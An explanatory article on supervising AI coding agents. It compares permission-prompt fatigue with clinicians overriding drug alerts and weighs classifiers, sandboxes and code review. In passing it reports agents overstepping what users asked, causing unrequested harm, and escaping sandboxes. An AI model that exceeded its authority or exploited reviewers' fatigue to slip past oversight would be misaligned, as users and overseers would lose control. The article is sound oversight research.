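Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and found no sign that they used more safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey was self-reported and its sample was not representative, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

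Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test how closely they attended to permission prompts, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

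The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automatic check that lets Claude work for longer. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same at the start. A third of the users surveyed by Salerno and colleagues also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Experienced users therefore probably supervise the direction of the work, but that gives them little protection against a single dangerous command.

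### What doctors do with drug warnings

Hospitals had the same problem long before anyone used coding agents. When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic or that the drug interacts with another one. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

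Many of these overrides were right. A patient may have taken two drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the interaction. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. An override rate alone therefore does not measure how much danger doctors are ignoring.

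*Alert fatigue* occurs when warnings take up so much time and mental energy that people dismiss important ones along with irrelevant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a shift from deliberate to habitual thinking as alerts accumulate. A doctor who has dismissed the same harmless warning 50 times recognises it without weighing it. In a 2025 survey, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Doctors who see only one or two alerts a day can also have high override rates, so the number of alerts doesn't fully explain why doctors dismiss them. People have good reason to distrust an alert that is usually wrong, even if it rarely appears.

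We would therefore expect people to take warnings more seriously when a larger share of them matter, and some evidence supports this. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849 alerts, compared with about 8% at the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The two groups of doctors also differed in other ways.

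Another hospital sorted its alerts into three levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. The mandatory alerts concerned more serious errors and were probably harder to dismiss, so prescribers' closer attention to them can explain only part of the difference. The 52,146 reminders interrupted people but had almost no other effect. When the hospital in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly.

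### What a filter must catch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, that one of those actions is harmful, and that the user spends 10 seconds on each prompt. The user then spends about 33 minutes a day checking for one harmful action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If that means four hours each working day, the prompts take up about 14% of the user's time with it.

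A filter that passes on only 10 of the 200 actions and lets the rest go ahead would cut the time to 100 seconds. The user could spend a full minute on each remaining prompt and still finish in 10 minutes. The danger is that the harmful action may be among the 190 that go ahead. The filter is at least as safe as the full set of prompts if

chance that the filter passes on the harmful action ≥ chance that the user catches it among 200 ÷ chance that the user catches it among 10.

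The answer depends heavily on how attentive the user was at the start. The last row of the table uses the rates from Anthropic's testers. If a user catches 17% of harmful commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150, the average over the day is 8%. If the user sees only 10 prompts, the average is still 17%.

| User | Catches the harmful action among 200 | Catches it among 10 | Share of harmful actions the filter must pass on |
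|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Distracted by the volume | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Similar to Anthropic's testers | 8% | 17% | 47% |

A filter that chose 10 actions at random would include the harmful one only 5% of the time, so even the least attentive user needs one much better than chance. An imperfect filter could easily cause the careful user to stop fewer harmful actions. If it showed the user 83% of harmful actions, the careful user would stop about 79% of all harmful actions, down from 90%. The user in the last row would stop 14%, up from 8%.

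Catching 17% of harmful commands is still poor, because the user approves most of the ones the filter finds. If the filter blocked those commands itself, it would stop 83%. However, it would sometimes block actions the user wanted, and it would need a way to correct those mistakes.

### Designs that reduce the number of prompts

Anthropic's *auto mode* for Claude Code uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to check actions that could do real damage. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

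In an early test, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Users who choose this design leave some decisions about what they meant to the classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the design was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

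The classifier later blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

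Isolated workspaces, or *sandboxes*, limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by restricting what it can reach. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. But sandboxes are less convenient. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that giving the agent access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as OpenAI discovered when its agents escaped restricted environments.

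A user could instead require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions a day would need approval for one or two of them. But the estimate relied on Claude's own classifications. Reversible actions can also do lasting harm if nobody notices them in time. For example, an agent can correct a mistaken price change, but some customers may already have paid the wrong price.

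Users can also write rules in advance for what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals and who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought back the approval prompts. The rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

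Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit if there were no such rule, but the experiment with its testers supports the argument. A regulator or employer could instead require evidence that supervision works. For example, it could occasionally show reviewers harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and record how many they refuse.

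### Required review of AI-written code

Many teams also require a person to check the code an agent writes before they use it. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. Some of these rules are probably personal habits, since about a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers. Companies that let agents work unattended also keep this check. According to Anthropic, Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has their finished changes ready for review by morning.

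Reviewing code has advantages over approving commands because the reviewer can see the whole change, return to it later and test it before it affects anyone. But agents can produce code faster than people can read it, and 69% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. Keen users may have been more productive anyway, but an increase of this size can create a bottleneck in review. A team with 40 hours a week to review 100 pull requests can spend 24 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 125, reviewers can cut their time to about 19 minutes each, or keep to 24 minutes and leave 25 unreviewed every week. After four weeks, the backlog would be 100 pull requests, a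 full week of review work.

Reviewers appear to spend less time checking code written with AI. Salerno and colleagues cite research which found that developers accepted pull requests written partly by AI faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Some of those changes may have been simpler. But half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues admitted that they sometimes accepted code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% feared being blamed for code they had not fully understood or no longer considered their own.

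A company that wants its review rule to last therefore has to pay for reviewers' time or limit how much code its agents submit. It could have people closely read only the changes that affect security, payments or customer data, and rely on automated tests for the rest. That would leave reviewers more time for the code most likely to cause serious harm, but the company would run some code that nobody had read.
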